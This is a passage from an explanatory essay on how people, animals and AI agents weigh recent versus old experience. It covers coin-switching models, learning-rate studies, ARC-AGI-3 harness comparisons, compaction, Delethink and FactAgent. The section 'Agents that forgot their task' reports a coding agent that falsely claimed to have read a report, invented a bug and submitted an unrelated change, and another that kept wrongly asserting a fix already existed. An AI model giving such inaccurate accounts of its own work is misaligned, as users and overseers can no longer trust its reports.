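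Real observations are easier to summarize, partly because they overlap. A wet street and a wet umbrella both indicate rain, so an agent can compress its record without losing much. The agent may also have a good idea of what is likely to matter. Suppose it correctly expects a 90 percent chance that its success will depend on one of 100 particular yes-or-no facts. If it records only those facts and guesses the rest, it will be right 95 percent of the time with a record of 100 bits. A driver in a foreign city can safely remember the road signs and forget the colour of the parked cars, because what matters to a driver is similar from city to city.

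A compact summary saves space only because the agent knows which facts matter, and an agent in an unfamiliar situation may not know this. For example, a visitor who doesn't know that the local kerb colours show where parking is legal probably won't remember the colour of the kerb where they parked. Once they learn the rule, they can apply it to every street they see from then on, but not to the street where they left the car, because they can't recall the kerb's colour.

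An agent may also be unable to tell from its summary that something is missing. Hutter points out that even a map that puts all histories into a single state produces an MDP whose equations have an exact solution, so the agent can't detect a bad map by solving them. He proposes comparing maps instead. If splitting a state in two changes the best values or the best action, the agent was ignoring something relevant. But the agent can run this test on its past experience only if it recorded the detail that distinguishes the two halves. If it threw that detail away, it has to collect new experience, which may be impossible if the decisive event happened only once.

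The safest approach is to act on a compact summary but keep the full record in storage, so that the agent can build a new summary when it learns that it was tracking the wrong things. This is practical for some artificial agents. A record of 100 bytes per second takes about 3.2 gigabytes per year, which fits on a cheap memory card, although continuous video would need far more. The difficulty is then finding the relevant entry among millions, which is also a problem for language-model agents that condense their own transcripts. An agent that keeps such an archive no longer assumes it can discard its history, and uses the summary only to save computation.

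## Do people and animals rely on recent experience?

Discarding old evidence saves space, and when the world changes it can also lead to better predictions than giving that evidence full weight. For example, a commuter who averages ten years of travel times will misjudge the journey in the week after a new bridge opens, and would do better to go by the last few trips.

### A coin that switches

Suppose a coin lands heads either 80 or 20 percent of the time, and after each toss there is a 10 percent chance that it switches from one bias to the other. The agent knows these numbers but can't see which bias the coin has now. Let $b$ be its credence that the coin favours heads on the next toss. If the toss lands heads, Bayes' rule changes this to

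$$x = \frac{0.8\,b}{0.8\,b + 0.2\,(1-b)}$$

and if it lands tails, 0.8 and 0.2 change places. The agent then allows for a possible switch:

$$b_{\text{next}} = 0.9x + 0.1(1-x) = 0.1 + 0.8x$$

The table follows an agent that starts at 0.5 and sees heads, heads, tails.

| Toss | Credence before the toss | After seeing it | After allowing for a switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
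| Heads | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| Tails | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.55 |

The order of the tosses matters here, unlike for a coin with a fixed unknown bias. Tails, heads, heads leads to 0.77 instead of 0.55 because the heads are more recent.

Old tosses lose their influence quickly. Changing the first toss from heads to tails lowers the agent's next credence by 0.48. If more heads follow, the difference shrinks to 0.27 after one, 0.09 after two and 0.02 after three. It shrinks more slowly if the later tosses alternate, because alternation leaves the agent less sure of the current bias.

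The next table shows how often different agents would win a bet on the next toss at even odds.

| What the agent uses | Bets won |
|---|---|
| The last toss | 64.4% |
| The last three tosses, weighted correctly | 65.5% |
| The last five tosses, weighted correctly | 65.9% |
| All tosses, weighted correctly | about 66% |
| 1,000 tosses, all counted equally | about 51% |

The short-memory assumption is almost exactly right for this coin. Counting all past tosses equally is little better than guessing, because the coin favours each side for about half of the 1,000 tosses.

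However, the agent needed to know both biases and the chance of a switch. An agent that has to learn these numbers needs a much longer record. It can't see the switches, but even if it could, it would need about 100 tosses to estimate the 10 percent chance to within 3 percentage points. So an agent that can predict the next toss from recent tosses alone may still need older ones to learn how far back to look.

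### Reacting to streaks that mean nothing

People often behave as if the world were changing when it isn't. *Sequential effects* (Yu and Cohen, 2008) reanalysed an experiment in which six people pressed one of two buttons to report whether they saw a small "o" or a large "O". The order was random, so earlier letters could not help anyone predict the next one. Yet people responded faster when a letter continued a run of repetitions or alternations, and more slowly when it broke the run.

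If people thought that repetitions had a fixed but unknown probability, these reactions should have weakened with practice, because each new letter would add less to what they already knew. But the reactions were just as strong in the second half of the experiment, after 840 trials, as in the first. Yu and Cohen found a better match in a learner who thinks that the probability of a repetition stays the same from one trial to the next with probability $\alpha$ and otherwise takes a new random value. If $x_t$ is 1 for a repetition and 0 for an alternation, the learner's predicted probability of a repetition, $P_t$, approximately follows

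$$P_{t+1} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}(1-\alpha) + \tfrac{1}{3}\alpha x_t + \tfrac{2}{3}\alpha P_t$$

Such a learner needs to store only its latest prediction. Each trial influenced people's responses about 0.57 times as much as the trial after it, so the last five trials carried 94 percent of the total weight. The model fitted this pattern with $\alpha = 0.77$, which corresponds to the odds changing about once every four trials.

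Yu and Cohen suggest that truly random sequences may be rare in nature, so looking for temporary patterns is usually useful. This is plausible, but they did not measure how often natural patterns change. A simple fading average also fitted the response times about as well as the full Bayesian calculation, so the data don't show that people reason about change. *Devaluation of Unchosen Options* provides some support from another task, where the same model predicted people's choices better than a rival model that learns at different rates from good and bad surprises.

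### Learning faster when the world is less stable

A fading memory is more useful if the agent can adjust how quickly it fades. Psychologists often describe this with a *learning rate*, $\eta$. After each outcome $y_t$, the learner moves its estimate $V_t$ part of the way towards what it has just seen:

$$V_{t+1} = V_t + \eta\,(y_t - V_t)$$

The last ten outcomes carry 65 percent of the weight at a learning rate of 0.1 and 97 percent at a rate of 0.3.

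In *Learning the value of information in an uncertain world*, Behrens, Woolrich and colleagues (2007) tested whether people change their learning rate to suit the situation. Eighteen people repeatedly chose between a blue and a green rectangle. In a stable phase of 120 trials, blue was correct 75 percent of the time. In a volatile phase of 170 trials, the odds switched between 80 percent blue and 80 percent green every 30 or 40 trials. Half the participants started with the stable phase and half with the volatile phase. Learning rates were higher in the volatile phase whichever came first, and they were close to those of a Bayesian learner doing the same task.

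The experimenters had told participants that the odds depended only on recent outcomes, so the study can't show that people favour recent evidence without prompting. But the instruction doesn't explain why they favoured it more in one phase than the other. Behrens and colleagues report that the Bayesian model predicted choices only slightly better than a model with one fixed learning rate per person, 87 percent against 85 percent, although the fixed-rate model had the advantage of being fitted to each person's learning. In *Learning Myopia*, Jones and Sieck found a similar flexibility when people learned to classify items. How much people relied on recent answers depended on how the answers followed one another in the task.

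Rats can adjust even more abruptly. In *The rat approximates an ideal detector of changes in rates of reward* (Gallistel, Mark and colleagues, 2001), rats pressed two levers for rewarding brain stimulation. In the phase when conditions changed most often, described in Gallistel's *Deconstructing the Law of Effect*, the ratio between the levers' reward rates changed at an unannounced moment in each two-hour session. There were five possible ratios, from 9:1 to 1:9. Rats normally divide their time between levers in proportion to the rewards they get from each. In more than 100 sessions, they often switched to the new division of time within five rounds of visiting both levers. They did so about as soon as a Bayesian calculation gave any appreciable chance that the rates had changed.

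This speed is possible because a large change soon produces clear evidence. Suppose a lever that made a reward available every 7.1 seconds on average now does so every 62.5 seconds. If a rat checks the lever constantly, a 30-second stretch without a reward is about 42 times as likely under the new rate as under the old one.

Gallistel argues that no averaging window explains this behaviour, since a narrow one would make the rat react to random variation and a wide one would make it slow to adapt to real changes. He proposes that the animal keeps a record of events since the last change it detected and looks for when the rate most likely changed again. Once the evidence for a change is strong enough, it bases its new estimate only on what happened afterwards. The record it uses may therefore cover a minute or several hours, depending on how long the rate has been stable. Kheifets and Gallistel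 (2012), in *Mice take calculated risks*, report that mice also adjust to changed probabilities more quickly and abruptly than gradual learning from rewards can explain.

### Small samples are not always recent ones

Other experiments suggest that people base decisions on very little experience. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) gave 100 students choices between pairs of options. Half the students read the odds. The others pressed two buttons as often as they liked to see sample outcomes from each option, then made one choice for real money. The table shows how many took the gamble in three of the six problems.

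| Gamble and alternative | Read the odds | Sampled outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of winning 4, or a certain 3 | 36% | 88% |
| 10% chance of winning 32, or a certain 3 | 48% | 20% |
| 10% chance of losing 32, or a certain loss of 3 | 36% | 72% |

Students who sampled acted as if rare outcomes mattered less than their probability warranted. Much of this came from small samples rather than forgetting. The typical student drew only 15 outcomes per problem, and 18 of the 25 students who could have won 32 never saw that outcome while sampling. Even a student who perfectly remembered drawing seven zeros would have taken the certain 3.

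Hertwig and colleagues also found some evidence of recency. They split each student's draws from each option into an earlier and a later half, then predicted the student's choice from the average payoffs in each half alone. The later half predicted 75 percent of choices, compared with 59 percent for the earlier half.

Fox and Hadar objected in 2006 that unrepresentative samples could explain the neglect of rare events. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, argue that such samples explain only part of it. An earlier experiment by Barron and Erev, which Hertwig and colleagues describe, also suggests this. People chose between the first pair of options in the table many times, seeing the result each time, and 63 percent of choices went to the gamble. Anyone who took the gamble 20 times had about a 99 percent chance of getting zero at least once,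 so most people must have known that zero was possible.

But a small sample can also come from older experience. Plonsky, Teodorescu and Erev (2015), in *Reliance on small samples, the wavy recency effect, and similarity-based learning*, propose that people look for earlier occasions that resemble the present one. Suppose a gamble's last three results were loss, loss, win. Someone using this method recalls the other times this sequence occurred and chooses whichever option did best next. There may be only a few such occasions, and they may be hundreds of trials old. Plonsky and colleagues show that this works better than relying on the most recent outcomes across wide classes of changing environments. Hochman and Erev (2013), in *The partial-reinforcement extinction effect and the contingent-sampling hypothesis*, found that a model of this kind fitted their data best when it compared sequences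 of four outcomes.

The method uses a short window to decide which memories are relevant, but the memories can come from any time. The agent that Veness and colleagues built similarly uses its window to select among counts from its entire experience.

People's reactions to rare wins are hard to explain by fading memory alone. If that were the explanation, a win would make a gamble most attractive on the next trial and a little less attractive on each trial after that. *Learning in settings with partial feedback and the wavy recency effect* reports that people are instead relatively likely to gamble on the next trial, least likely on the one after that, and then increasingly likely for about 15 trials before their interest declines again. Rare losses produce a similar wave only when people also see what the rejected option would have paid.

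Searching for similar occasions can produce the dip. Suppose a gamble wins 10 percent of the time and a player has seen five earlier wins. There is a 59 percent chance that none of those wins was followed immediately by another, so that the player has never seen a gamble win just after a win. This doesn't explain the brief enthusiasm before the dip, and Plonsky and colleagues found that people's reactions were wavier than such rules predict, so they add that people sometimes follow trends.

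The pattern is not universal. Earlier work found that some people repeat a choice that led to a rare win while others avoid it, and a single fading-memory curve is unlikely to describe both groups. *On the nature of recency after rare event in decisions from experience* later examined 3 million choices by 8,000 people in 139 studies.

### Can a small sample be an advantage?

Yaakov Kareev argued in *Seven (Indeed, Plus or Minus Two) and the Detection of Correlations* (2000) that a limited memory may help people notice correlations. A small sample often makes a correlation look stronger than it is, so someone who can consider only about seven cases at once may detect it sooner. Peter Juslin and Henrik Olsson replied in a 2005 comment that his argument ignores false alarms, because small samples also show correlations that don't exist.

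Suppose a dark morning sky predicts the afternoon's weather correctly either 80 percent of the time or only half the time, which is no better than chance. An observer decides that the sign is useful if it has been right often enough.

| Days observed | Correct days required | Detects a useful sign | Accepts a useless sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 6 | 58% | 6.3% |
| 28 | 24 | 31% | 0.009% |
| 28 | 19 | 96% | 4.4% |

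The first two rows support Kareev, because when the observer requires the same proportion of correct days in both, the smaller sample is more likely to reveal a useful sign. The last row supports Juslin and Olsson, since an observer with 28 days can use a lower threshold and do better on both counts. Kareev maintained in a published reply that the effect holds. It may hold for people who use the same threshold for every sample size, or who lose much more by missing a real relationship than by imagining one. But an observer who uses evidence well gains nothing from having less of it. A small sample is useful mainly because it takes less time to collect.

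### Acting on a single old episode

People and animals also act on single events that happened long ago. A rat that falls ill a few hours after tasting an unfamiliar food may avoid that food for weeks, even though most of its recent meals were harmless.

Lengyel and Dayan (2007) argue in *Hippocampal Contributions to Control* that memories of single episodes should be most useful early in learning. They compared two ways of choosing a series of actions to reach a reward. A *model-based* agent uses all its experience to estimate where each action leads, then searches for the best plan. An *episodic* agent remembers the exact series of actions that brought its best result so far, and repeats those actions when it returns to the same place.

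The model-based agent uses its experience more efficiently and would always do better if its calculations were perfect. But it may have to search an enormous number of possibilities, while repeating what worked requires almost no calculation. With three possible results at each of 12 steps, for example, the agent has to consider 531,441 endpoints, and an animal is bound to make errors. Errors matter most early on, when the agent has little evidence that one action is better than another and a small mistake can make the worse one look better.

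In their simulations, the episodic agent did better than an error-prone model-based agent when both had very little experience. Its lead lasted longer when each choice had more possible results. The episodic agent then improved very little, because it kept repeating a series of actions that had succeeded partly by luck, and the model-based agent overtook it.

This is an argument about what animals ought to do, and its strength depends on the size of their errors, which Lengyel and Dayan chose themselves. They cite evidence that as animals learn a task, control of behaviour passes from the hippocampus, a brain region important for remembering episodes, to the striatum, which is involved in habits. This evidence fits their account but does not fully test it, because the studies did not rule out an intermediate stage of model-based planning.

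Their argument also complicates the case for forgetting. They point out that constant change limits how much relevant experience an agent can collect, so the agent may never get far beyond the early stage in which single episodes help most. Change can make an old episode useless, but the episode becomes very useful if the same conditions return.

*Analyses of Markov decision process structure regarding the possible strategic use* of memory treats episodic memory as something an agent searches by content. A smell or a street corner reminds the agent of the last time it encountered it, and the agent can then recall what followed. The analysis assumes that the latest matching episode always comes to mind, so recency matters only among episodes that match. If someone was last at that corner nine years ago, the episode they recall is nine years old. In the analysis, this kind of memory was the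 most flexible way of telling apart situations that look alike. Holding an observation in mind was less flexible, and fixed associations with the present scene didn't help.

Some events may also be worth remembering because they were extreme. *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making* proposes that an agent with time to think of only a few possible outcomes should favour those that are reasonably likely and far from average. Suppose an action gains 1 point 99 percent of the time and loses 200 points otherwise. An agent that recalls four outcomes in proportion to their frequency has a 96 percent chance of overlooking the loss. If it also weights outcomes by their distance from the average, it is equally likely to recall a gain or a loss each time, and the chance of overlooking the loss falls to 6 percent. Its estimate is then biased towards extreme outcomes, but a slightly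 pessimistic agent may fare better than one that overlooks the loss. This weighting can't help the students who never drew the rare outcome, because they had no such event to recall.

### Ignoring old evidence without losing it

People can act on recent experience without forgetting older experience. Someone who has moved house goes home to the new address every evening but can still give directions to the old one. Experiments that measure only which outcomes influence the next choice can't distinguish this person from someone who has forgotten the old address.

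Remembering old conditions helps an agent adapt quickly when they return. After a long run of heads, the agent with the switching coin has a credence of 0.87 that the coin favours heads. Two tails reduce this to 0.32. The agent changes its mind this quickly because it remembers the coin's other bias. An agent that had to relearn that bias would need many more tosses.

Gallistel and colleagues saw signs of such retained knowledge in their rats. When the reward rates changed after staying the same for many sessions, the rats adjusted slowly. At the start of later sessions, they sometimes went back to dividing their time as they had before the change, so they must still have remembered the old rates after they had stopped acting on them.

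Behrens and colleagues cite a study of macaques with damage to part of the anterior cingulate cortex, a region that responds to how changeable rewards are. Unlike healthy monkeys, these monkeys based each choice only on the most recent outcome.

The rats also show why a preference for recent evidence can depend on the distant past. Rats with a long history of stable rewards responded slowly to a change, while those used to frequent changes responded almost at once. Two animals could therefore have the same experience for an hour and still react differently to what comes next, because of what happened weeks before.

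## How do AI agents fare on new tasks when their memory is cut?

Some of the best-known AI agents chose their actions from a very short window of recent experience. The 2015 version of DQN (Mnih et al.) learned Atari video games and picked each move from the last four frames of the screen, a method called *frame stacking*. Four frames cover only a fraction of a second, but that is often enough because most of the relevant facts in these games are visible on the screen, and a few frames show where things are going and how fast. The agent also had tens of millions of steps to learn each game's rules. In *Memory Lens*, Dann, Hofmann and Nowozin (2016) trained such agents on 49 games and recorded 10,000 plays of each to find out how much of the window the agents used. They estimated how many bits of information each older frame provided about the agent's move beyond what the newer frames provided.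 The amount differed sharply from game to game. Because these agents never saw more than four frames, the study could not show how much a longer memory would have helped.

### Games without instructions

The Atari agents practised each game for a long time before they were tested on it. ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, tests how well an agent plays games it hasn't seen before. At each turn, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and presses one of a few keys or selects a cell. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the first level of each game is easy and introduces the controls, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers considered only games that at least two people could finish.

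The score measures how few actions an agent needs compared with people. If the median person who completed a level took $h$ actions and the agent took $a$, the agent's score for that level is

$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right)$$

and a level it doesn't complete counts as zero. (This is how *VISTA* (2026) gives the official scorer's formula. The designers' paper prints the square outside the cap, which makes a difference only for agents that beat the human baseline.) Suppose the median person takes 20 actions. An agent that also takes 20 scores 100 percent, one that takes 40 scores 25 percent, and one that takes 100 scores 4 percent. In the official tests, an agent that reaches five times the human number has to stop.

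Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights rise from 1 for the first level to 5 for the last, for a total of 15. An agent that completes only the first three levels, as efficiently as the median person, scores 6/15, or 40 percent. If it takes twice as many actions, it scores 10 percent. The final result is the average over all games.

Only moves in the game count as actions, so an agent can think for as long as it likes without penalty. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) points out that retesting a control therefore lowers the score, while looking up an earlier test in a log does not. In the example with 20 actions, an agent that needs five extra moves to rediscover what the keys do scores 64 percent instead of 100.

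The best model at the benchmark's release, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 percent. *Workspace Optimization* (2026) reports that the foundation changed the human baseline and republished fifteen games on April 14, so scores from before and after that date aren't directly comparable. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 replays of two later models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, which scored 0.43 and 0.18 percent. Opus 4.7 completed the first level of one game in 37 actions while misunderstanding what a click did, then carried the misunderstanding into the second level and never recovered. In another game, GPT-5.5 correctly described a mirror effect but didn't commit to the idea, and went on to consider whether it was playing Tetris, Frogger or Pong.

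### What GPT-5.6 Sol forgot between moves

This analysis led OpenAI to examine how its own models played. OpenAI reported the results in July 2026 in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*. The settings concern the *harness*, the program that shows the game to the model and passes on its moves.

After every move, the official harness discarded the private reasoning that GPT-5.6 Sol had written before choosing it. The model could still see its past moves and the brief notes accompanying them, but not the plans and insights behind them, so it had to work out the game afresh each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. A full grid has 4,096 cells, so if each takes at least one character, that limit leaves room for at most 42 grids. Some later levels require about 50 actions even from an efficient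 player. By the end of such a level, the agent may no longer see anything from the first level, where the game introduced its controls.

OpenAI changed both settings. Its harness preserved the model's reasoning from one move to the next and, when the conversation grew too long, replaced old material with a summary, a technique called *compaction*. On the 25 public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score nearly tripled, from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and the model produced about a sixth as many output tokens (words and pieces of words). OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48 percent. It also mentions a score of 7.8 percent for the same model, but that is not a like-for-like baseline.

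### GPT-6 Astra with and without its reasoning

In September 2026, the foundation ran a similar comparison on a stronger model, GPT-6 Astra, using 55 games that it keeps mostly private and that are harder than the public ones. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7 percent with the Standard harness, which lets a model carry forward notes it chooses. It scored 99.9 percent with the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's reasoning between moves and compacts long conversations.

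These are Astra's best results with each harness, and they came at different levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before answering. The table compares the harnesses at the same effort level.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
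| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

When its reasoning was preserved, Astra did almost equally well however much it thought before each move. With the Standard harness, more thinking usually helped a great deal, perhaps because the model had to reconstruct earlier conclusions. But Astra did better with no private reasoning than with a little. This may be because a model without private reasoning thinks in its visible replies, which the Standard harness keeps, though ARC Prize did not test this explanation.

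Astra's notes were compact summaries like those discussed earlier. One of them, "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", recorded the turn, the player's position, whether it was carrying anything and which way it faced. Others listed the positions of controls and the remaining steps of a plan. With these notes, Astra achieved a score that no model had come near six months earlier, but the notes omitted something that the preserved reasoning contained.

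In games Astra solved with both harnesses, preserving the reasoning with the Provider Adapter also meant that runs used 49 percent fewer tokens and took less than a third of the time. With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels.

### What these comparisons leave open

Neither experiment included an agent that could always see its full history. The better-performing agents also lost details of what they had seen, because compaction produces a summary. The results favour a summary and preserved reasoning over a recent window with brief notes, but they don't show whether the full record would have been better still.

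Both experiments also changed several settings at once. *When the harness decides success* (2026) points out that OpenAI reported only the combined effect of preserving reasoning and using compaction. The two settings address different kinds of loss. When old moves disappear from view, the agent loses evidence about the game. Discarding its reasoning removes no evidence, because an ideal agent could redo that reasoning from the same record of moves, but a real agent may need a lot of computation to do so and may reach a different conclusion. If most of the improvement came from preserving reasoning, the experiments would be stronger evidence for the value of storing conclusions than for the value of old observations.

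Training is another possible cause. OpenAI trains its models with access to their past reasoning, so the official harness put GPT-5.6 Sol in a situation it had not been trained for. A model that had learned to write everything important in its notes might have done better.

OpenAI had an interest in the result of the July test, since it tested its own model and ended its report by recommending its own software. The September test, by the benchmark's designers, found a large effect in the same direction with a different model and different games. But both models came from OpenAI, and other companies' models may depend less on their past reasoning. ARC Prize also notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world. Still, a gap of more than 35 points for the same model on the same games is strong evidence that an agent learning unfamiliar rules does worse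 when it loses its earlier thoughts.

### Agents that forgot their task

*Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026) describes two cases in which a program scored the parts of a coding agent's record and kept the highest-scoring ones. In one case, the agent had instructions to analyse a reported software problem without fixing it. The program dropped the 9,116-character task but kept a 215-character introduction that the agent had written. The agent then claimed to have read the report, invented a bug in a command that did not exist, spent about twenty steps searching for imaginary files and submitted an unrelated change.

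The other agent lost the record of a repair it had just made. When it reread the file, it found code it did not remember writing and concluded that the problem "had already been fixed". It repeated this conclusion until the session ended. Both agents could have recovered the missing information with ordinary tools, but they had no sign that anything was missing.

These isolated cases don't establish how often agents fail in this way, but they illustrate a warning in *SemaClaw* (2026) about compaction. If a summary omits a user's instruction or misreports the result of an earlier step, the agent builds on the error and can't correct it without the original record. Dropping the oldest text has a different weakness, since the most recent material may not be the most relevant.

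A full record also lets an agent test new ideas against old evidence. The first agent described in *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* kept its memory in prose and condensed 2,416 entries into 106, but it couldn't run a prose rule against its past moves to check it. Later versions wrote rules as small programs and ran them on a log of every action so far, so the agent could see when a rule needed revising. *PRO-LONG* (2026) reports tests in which several agents with access to a log scored below 5 percent in their first one or two episodes and then reached 20 to 40 percent. Agents without the log mostly stayed near the lowest scores.

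### Training on the current board

Other experiments suggest that language models learn better with less history. In *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States*, Yuan and Xie (2026) trained two small models to solve three kinds of puzzle one move at a time. The puzzles were Sudoku, Sokoban (pushing boxes onto targets) and Futoshiki (a number grid with "greater than" signs between some cells). After some practice on examples, the models learned by reinforcement, earning 1 point for a solved puzzle and nothing otherwise.

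Some models received the starting board and a list of their moves. Others received only the current board, which is a complete Markov state in these puzzles. A control group received every board and every move so far. The table gives the average success rate over 128 attempts per puzzle.

| Model and puzzle | Starting board and moves | All boards and moves | Current board only |
|---|---|---|---|
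| Qwen3-4B, Sudoku | 93.5% | 91.1% | 97.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, Sokoban | 2.3% | 57.4% | 76.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, Futoshiki | 0.1% | 44.4% | 75.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, Sudoku | 0.0% | 83.0% | 86.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, Sokoban | 1.0% | 43.6% | 89.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, Futoshiki | 61.3% | 67.4% | 79.8% |

The control group provides a fairer test of memory length than the contrast Yuan and Xie emphasise, between the first and last columns. A model that sees only its moves also has to work out what the board now looks like, so that contrast isn't mainly about memory length. The control group's models had all the information that those in the last column had, and more, yet they did worse in every case, by 3 to 46 points. On harder puzzles than those in training, the models that saw only the current board did better than the control group in five of six comparisons.

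A simpler task helps explain why. A lock has ten positions, and at each one the agent chooses between two actions, one that moves it forward and one that sends it back to the start. A small network that saw the current position learned the combination within 30,000 steps, while one that saw its past actions had not opened the lock after 800,000. The lock has only ten positions, but there are 1,023 possible action histories, even counting only those with nine actions or fewer. An agent that sees the position automatically applies what it learned after one history to every other history that ends at the same position.

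The puzzle-solving models had no access to the real board during testing. A separate model predicted each new board from the previous one and the latest move. Yuan and Xie prove that if each prediction is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$, the errors add at most

$$2H^3\varepsilon$$

to their bound on the reward lost over $H$ steps, where each step is worth at most 1 point. For ten steps, one error in 100,000 adds at most 0.02 points, but one error in 1,000 adds up to 2 points out of a possible 10. A compact state therefore has to be accurate, especially in long tasks. Yuan and Xie make a related criticism of ordinary summaries, which shorten the history but don't necessarily preserve everything the agent needs.

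The advantage was less clear when the models were trained only to imitate example solutions. Qwen2.5-3B then solved 62.0 percent of Sudoku puzzles with the full history and 51.3 percent with only the current board. Some models trained on the full history by reinforcement learning also benefited from it. When Yuan and Xie hid the earlier boards and moves from Qwen3-4B during Sokoban, its success rate fell from 58.2 to 3.1 percent.

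They also didn't let the models reason step by step, because the models would then have predicted future boards themselves. Most AI agents can reason this way, so the advantage may be smaller for them. More importantly, the designers knew in advance that the current board was enough. A player starting an ARC-AGI-3 game doesn't know the rules, and the current grid doesn't show what each key did when the player tried it.

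### Reasoning in chunks

Long reasoning is a burden for most language models because they compare each new token with all the earlier ones. If a model thinks for ten times as long, it has to make about a hundred times as many comparisons. Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2025), in *The Markovian Thinker*, reduced this burden by making a model reason in chunks of about 8,000 tokens. After each chunk, their method, called Delethink, deletes everything except the question, the first hundred or so tokens of reasoning and the last 4,000. The model then continues from there. With up to five chunks, it can think for

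$$8{,}000 + 4 \times 4{,}000 = 24{,}000$$

tokens without ever having much more than 8,000 in view.

R1-Distill 1.5B, a small model, was trained on competition mathematics with Delethink. It did slightly better on three sets of competition problems than the same model trained to reason with all 24,000 tokens in view, and at least as well on science questions and programming. A model limited to 8,000 tokens of thinking in total did 5.5 percent worse than the Delethink model, so the extra chunks helped even though the Delethink model could not see most of them later. The Delethink model also kept improving when allowed to think for up to 128,000 tokens, far more than in training, while the others levelled off at about the length they had trained with.

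Delethink saves a lot of computation only when the reasoning is long. Below about 32,000 tokens, it can be slower because the model processes the carried-over text again. For reasoning that averages about 94,000 tokens, Aghajohari and colleagues estimate that Delethink would cut training time on a single H100 chip from 27 months to 7.

The model did slightly worse with chunks of 4,000 tokens than with 8,000, and considerably worse with 2,000, although it still improved with training. Larger models managed fairly well with no special training. When GPT-OSS-120B reasoned in chunks of 16,000 tokens, it solved 161 questions from a set of difficult science questions, compared with 159 when it could see all its reasoning. Crosswords were harder because the model has to keep track of the words it has found and may lose some when it deletes old text.

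The model itself writes the text that Delethink carries forward. Through training, it learns to put what it will need near the end of each chunk, so the last 4,000 tokens can serve as a summary. The question always stays in view, and in mathematics it contains all the facts of the problem, so the model can derive a lost step again. An agent exploring an unfamiliar place, however, may lose an observation that it can't repeat. Delethink is therefore good evidence that a model can reason for a long time with a fixed amount of text in view, but it doesn't test what happens when the deleted text contains the only record of an event.

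### A store of facts

Search agents gather new information as they go. *Dense Process Supervision for Search Agents via Fact Utility Estimation* (2026) describes FactAgent, which answers questions by searching Wikipedia for up to eight rounds. It extracts short facts and adds them to a store instead of keeping every page it has read. At each step, its input is only the question, the store and the latest search result. By the eighth round, an agent that keeps everything has almost four times as much text to process as FactAgent.

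The agent also has to learn which facts are worth storing, and a single reward for the right answer gives it little guidance. The training method therefore compares several attempts at the same question. If a fact appears in $N$ attempts and $S$ of them succeed, the method estimates the chance of success with that fact as

$$\frac{S + 0.5}{N + 1}$$

Suppose the agent makes eight attempts and half succeed. A fact that appears in four attempts, three of them successful, gets an estimate of 0.7. This is 0.2 above the average success rate, so the agent earns extra reward for storing the fact and for the search that found it.

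With a model of 7 billion parameters, FactAgent gave exactly the right answer to 51.2 percent of questions across seven sets, compared with 48.0 percent for the best of four other trained agents. With 3 billion parameters, it led by 45.4 percent to 44.3. The extra rewards seem to have mattered more than the store. Without them, the larger FactAgent scored 40.5 percent, lower than all four of the other trained agents. The main comparison reported no test that replaced the store with a full record while keeping the same rewards. An agent with a compact store can therefore compete with agents that keep more, but these results don't show that the store itself improved the answers.

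### When a longer context does harm

Language models often fail to ignore the parts of their record they don't need, though in theory an agent always can. In the repeated games, for example, old defections discouraged cooperation. OpenAI also says that filling more of the *context*, the text a model has in view, can slightly impair performance. Part of the improvement from compaction on ARC-AGI-3 may therefore have come from removing distractions.

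*AstroMemBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate spacecraft, compares compacted histories with complete ones. Each condition used the same 2,240 test cases. Adding routine operational records to the history lowered one agent's score by 8.97 points. With those records included, the agent scored 3.54 points higher when it compacted its history to fit a 128,000-token context than when it could see the full history in a 262,000-token context. The 95 percent confidence interval is 1.75 to 5.32 points, so the gain is small but unlikely to be due to chance.

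Separate memory systems, which store information and retrieve it when the agent needs it, also helped while the agent could still see the complete history. In tests without the routine records, two such systems raised the score by 4.43 and 5.50 points. After a restart, when the original conversation was no longer available, the same two systems raised the score by 54.61 and 38.33 points. Having too much history in view hurt these agents far less than having no access to it.
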